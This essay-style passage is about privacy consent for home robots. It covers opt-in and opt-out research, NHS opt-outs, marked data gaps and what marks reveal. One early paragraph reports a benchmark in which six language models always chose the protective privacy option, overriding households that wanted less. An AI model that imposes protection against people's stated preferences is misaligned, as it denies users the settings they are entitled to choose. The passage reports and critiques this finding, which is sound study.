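If people find privacy settings too much work, a language model could choose for them. For *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making* (2025), Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 scenes in which a robot picks up private information at home, varying the room, the people present, the kind of information and other factors from the theory of contextual integrity. Each of 450 Americans read three scenes and chose what the robot should do. The researchers put the same questions to ten language models from 2024 and 2025.

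On the yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot should tell people it has collected data, six of the models chose the protective option every time. They matched participants' answers 86.8% of the time because participants chose the protective option that often, and they were wrong every time someone wanted less protection. A household using one of these models would get a cautious robot whatever its members preferred.

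Giving the ten models one example of how a person had answered for another scene raised their average score from 0.46 to 0.66 out of 1, on a measure that counts the rarer answer as heavily as the common one. Grok 3, the best of them, improved partly by copying the example, and its yes-or-no answers were identical to the example's in about 90% of scenes. Copying works for someone whose wishes rarely change, but a person who doesn't mind the robot hearing a phone call about dinner may mind very much when the caller is a doctor. The participants answered on behalf of invented characters, and newer models may do better.

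A model that follows people's privacy preferences would also distort the data. For scenes that participants rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for sensitivity, they most often wanted the robot to keep nothing. A robot that followed this rule would automatically discard the scenes that people now hide by hand, but it could mark each deletion. However, it would have to see a pill bottle before it could discard the picture, and someone who doesn't trust it to do so will still hide the bottle in a drawer.

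### Consent rules as filters

Medical researchers have long studied how the wording of a request changes who ends up in the data. Under an opt-in rule, a hospital uses a patient's records for research only if the patient agrees, while an opt-out rule lets it use them unless the patient objects. In a systematic review, de Man and colleagues found 15 studies that reported how many people agreed. The table adds *REPRESENT* (2023), Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues' later study of a Swiss hospital.

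| Request | People asked | Share whose records researchers could use |
|---|---|---|
| Australian vaccine study, opt-in | 564 | 21.3% |
| Australian vaccine study, opt-out | 565 | 95.6% |
| American medical records, opt-out | 2,463 | 96.8% |
| 13 other opt-in studies combined | 72,418 | 84% |
| Geneva hospital, opt-in by post | 44,819 | 23% |

The 84% consent rate is a poor guide to what any one company should expect. Rates in the 13 studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%, and nearly half of the people came from one American survey that asked parents by telephone. Across the opt-in studies, 90.3% agreed when asked during registration or intake, but only 56.5% agreed when asked by post.

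The Australian study is the most informative because the researchers randomly assigned mothers to the two rules. When silence meant no, 21.3% wrote back to agree, and when silence meant yes, 4.4% wrote back to refuse. That leaves about 74% who apparently would have accepted either default without replying.

Among mothers asked to opt in, those with a university education were 3.4 times as likely to agree as those who had left school by about 16, and those with the highest incomes were twice as likely as those with the lowest. In the opt-out group, education and income made no significant difference. But the study had only 25 refusers, and the researchers didn't test whether one rule was more biased than the other. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a randomised trial that comes closer to testing this. In a study of angina that required a clinic visit, 38% of patients came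 under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. The opt-out group was in poorer health, so opt-in had apparently left out some of the sicker patients.

In Geneva, about 20% of patients with dementia signed, compared with 27% of those without it. Patients with cancer signed more often than others. Bosmani and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 17 studies in which people who consented always differed from those who didn't, but not in a consistent direction. A robot maker therefore can't assume that the households that consent are, for example, the healthier ones.

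When 4.4% of people are missing, the share of any group in the data can be off by at most 4.4 percentage points. That error is negligible for something half of all homes have, but it is enough to erase from the data a hazard found in only 4% of homes, if those homes all refuse.

These results only partly apply to robots. Defaults probably matter just as much. Tau stays out of bedrooms unless the customer opts in, so the homes that let it in are likely to be unusual. But a patient who ignores an opt-out letter leaves their existing record in the study, while a family that ignores one can still clear medicine off the counter before every visit. A maker could therefore truthfully report 95% consent and have hardly any footage of medicine. Researchers can also count the patients who didn't agree, but a company with all-or-nothing terms can't count the families that read them and decided not to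 get the robot.

A person's failure to opt out is also weak evidence that they agree. A participant in *The European Health Data Space*, an interview study about the EU's system for sharing health data, said of opt-outs, "You want people not even to think about opting out". A robot maker that followed this advice would get more footage, including footage of guests who never knew they could opt out.

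### One household under three sets of terms

In the earlier example of the father, his partner, their teenage daughter and the cleaner, the robot works on Thursday mornings, when the cleaner is also there. One Thursday she backs out of the bathroom while mopping and collides with the robot, which is carrying a glass jug. The jug breaks and cuts her hand.

Under all-or-nothing terms, the robot films every room it enters. The daughter keeps her door shut, the mother puts her doctor's letters in a drawer, and the cleaner closes the bathroom door because nobody asked whether she minds the cameras. With room-by-room limits, the family excludes both bedrooms, as well as the bathroom while the cleaner is in it. The mother now keeps her letters in her bedroom instead of the drawer. The last version has the same limits, but the company labels each excluded room and period.

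| | All-or-nothing | Room-by-room limits | Limits with marked gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Every room the robot enters, but no letters and little of the daughter or cleaner | Only the permitted rooms, with no sign of what is missing | The same footage, with a list of the rooms and hours withheld |
| **Incident record** | The collision from the moment the door opens | A blank wherever the camera faces the bathroom, which could be a fault | The same blank, labelled as a privacy limit |
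| **Supervisor's view** | A closed door | A closed door and an instruction to keep out | A closed door and a note that someone may come out |

If the family accepts the robot, all-or-nothing terms give engineers the most footage and the best video of the accident. A company that badly needs pictures of bedrooms would lose them by switching to room limits. It might get more natural footage of the kitchen in return if other families also stopped clearing things away, but whether they would is a guess.

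The marks don't recover any of the missing images. They help the supervisor most, because a supervisor who expects someone to come out can keep the robot away from the door. After the accident, a reviewer who knows the gap was deliberate can ask the cleaner what happened instead of looking for a broken camera.

Engineers can use marks for withheld hours to put a limit on the error. Suppose the marks show that households withheld 30% of bathroom hours, and medicine is in view during 2% of the recorded hours. The true share of all bathroom hours with medicine in view is then at least 1.4% (2% of the 70% recorded), and it could be as high as 31.4% if medicine was in view during every withheld hour. That range is too wide to be much use, but it shows engineers that they can't trust the 2%. The company could narrow it by asking some of these households, in confidence, what the robot would have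 seen. If they reported medicine in 10% of the withheld hours, the estimate would be 4.4%.

Marks alone can't supply the figure that inverse-probability weighting needs, because they don't show how often the withheld rooms had medicine in them.

### Marked gaps in health records

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) similarly lets patients opt out of sharing their health records for research. *Challenges in understanding inequities in help-seeking for possible cancer symptoms* reports that more than 5% have done so, and that the NHS publishes opt-out figures, which vary by age, sex and region. Researchers can therefore see how many people are missing, and roughly which groups they belong to, without seeing their records.

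Recording opt-outs has helped researchers check for gaps in health data. *NHS national data opt-outs* reports that up to May 2021 the gaps had little effect on how well a large research database represented the population. By the end of June, younger adults had become more likely to opt out, in response to a new plan for collecting data from family doctors. Opt-out records can show differences only between the groups they identify, and the researchers couldn't check whether ethnic groups still differed because those figures weren't available.

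Badly run data-sharing campaigns have set off several waves of opt-outs in Britain. A robot maker might see a similar wave of marks after a leak like iRobot's, and could at least tell from it that customers no longer trusted the company. If customers hid things in drawers instead, the maker would see tidier homes but no sign of that distrust.

Households in the study by Li and colleagues suggested that the robot notify people when it can't collect data. This comes close to a marked gap, but the notice would go to the residents, and for a marked gap the engineers would need a copy too.

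### What a mark gives away

Marking a medicine cabinet as off-limits to the robot hides the pills but shows that the household is hiding something, which moving them to a drawer would not. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 households someone has an illness they want to keep secret, and that 40 of these households mark the cabinet. Of the other 950, 95 mark it too. Anyone who sees a mark can then infer that the chance of such an illness is 40 in 135, or about 30%, up from 5%.

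A coarser label, showing only that the household had withheld something somewhere, would help because more families would have an ordinary reason to use it. A routine off period that applied to every home would reveal nothing about any of them. The table uses invented rates.

| Kind of mark | Households with the illness that have it | Other households that have it | Chance that a marked household has the illness |
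|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine cabinet withheld | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Something withheld in the home | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Routine off period | 100% | 100% | 5% |

Both remedies leave out information. With the coarse label, an operator can't tell whether the household has withheld a bank letter or a sleeping child. A separate warning that someone may come out would solve that, but it would also reveal that someone is home. A routine off period at night would remove every night-time fall from the record. Switching off at random times would distort the data less, but it would protect someone who always needs privacy at the same hour less well.

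Marks may matter even more within the family. A daughter who wants to keep something from her parents gains little if a mark on her room appears in her father's app. Storing everything at home keeps the mark from the company but not from him, and may make it easier for him to look. One answer is a pause button on the robot that anyone can press and that doesn't record who pressed it. But if only the cleaner is at home, it will be obvious who did. If something then went missing, pausing the robot for a private phone call could count against her. A carer who mistreats a patient could use the same button, although the mark would at least show investigators which period to ask about.

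### Keeping it cheap to withhold

Suppose Tau charged $30 for an open home and $40 for one with off-limits areas. A customer could pay $30, put the letters in a drawer and tell nobody. Tau would still lack footage of the letters, and it would also lose the off-limits mark that would have shown the gap. Gentler penalties, such as a slower robot or repeated reminders in the app that it learns less in this home, could have the same effect. Børnich's sliding scale of privacy is a penalty of this kind if the company applies it to rooms the owner hasn't restricted.

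Withholding data should reduce the service as little as possible. A robot can't clean a room it may not enter, but a company can separate what the robot needs to see now from what the company keeps. Some of the households that Li and colleagues studied wanted a privacy mode in which the robot carries on with other jobs without recording. A customer could then let it vacuum the bedroom while the company stored only the label. If an accident happened there, the label would be the only record, unless the household had agreed to keep the last minute of video at home and hand it over when someone got hurt.

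Robot makers can fairly object that many people may withhold recordings if they can do so without penalty, as the preference for protective options in the study by Sullivan and colleagues suggests. Tau presumably offers an hour's cleaning for $30 partly because it wants the footage. It could pay for recordings separately, but a family that needs the money may see little difference between that payment and a charge for privacy. The problem is smaller if the company buys only occasional hours, asks everyone who appears in them, and keeps the price of cleaning the same whether or not they agree.

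Even if marking something as private carries no penalty, hiding it can be easier. Putting away a pill bottle takes a few seconds and requires no trust in anyone, while marking a cabinet means opening an app and believing what it says. People will probably use marks mainly for rooms and regular hours, which they can set once, and keep hiding small things by hand.
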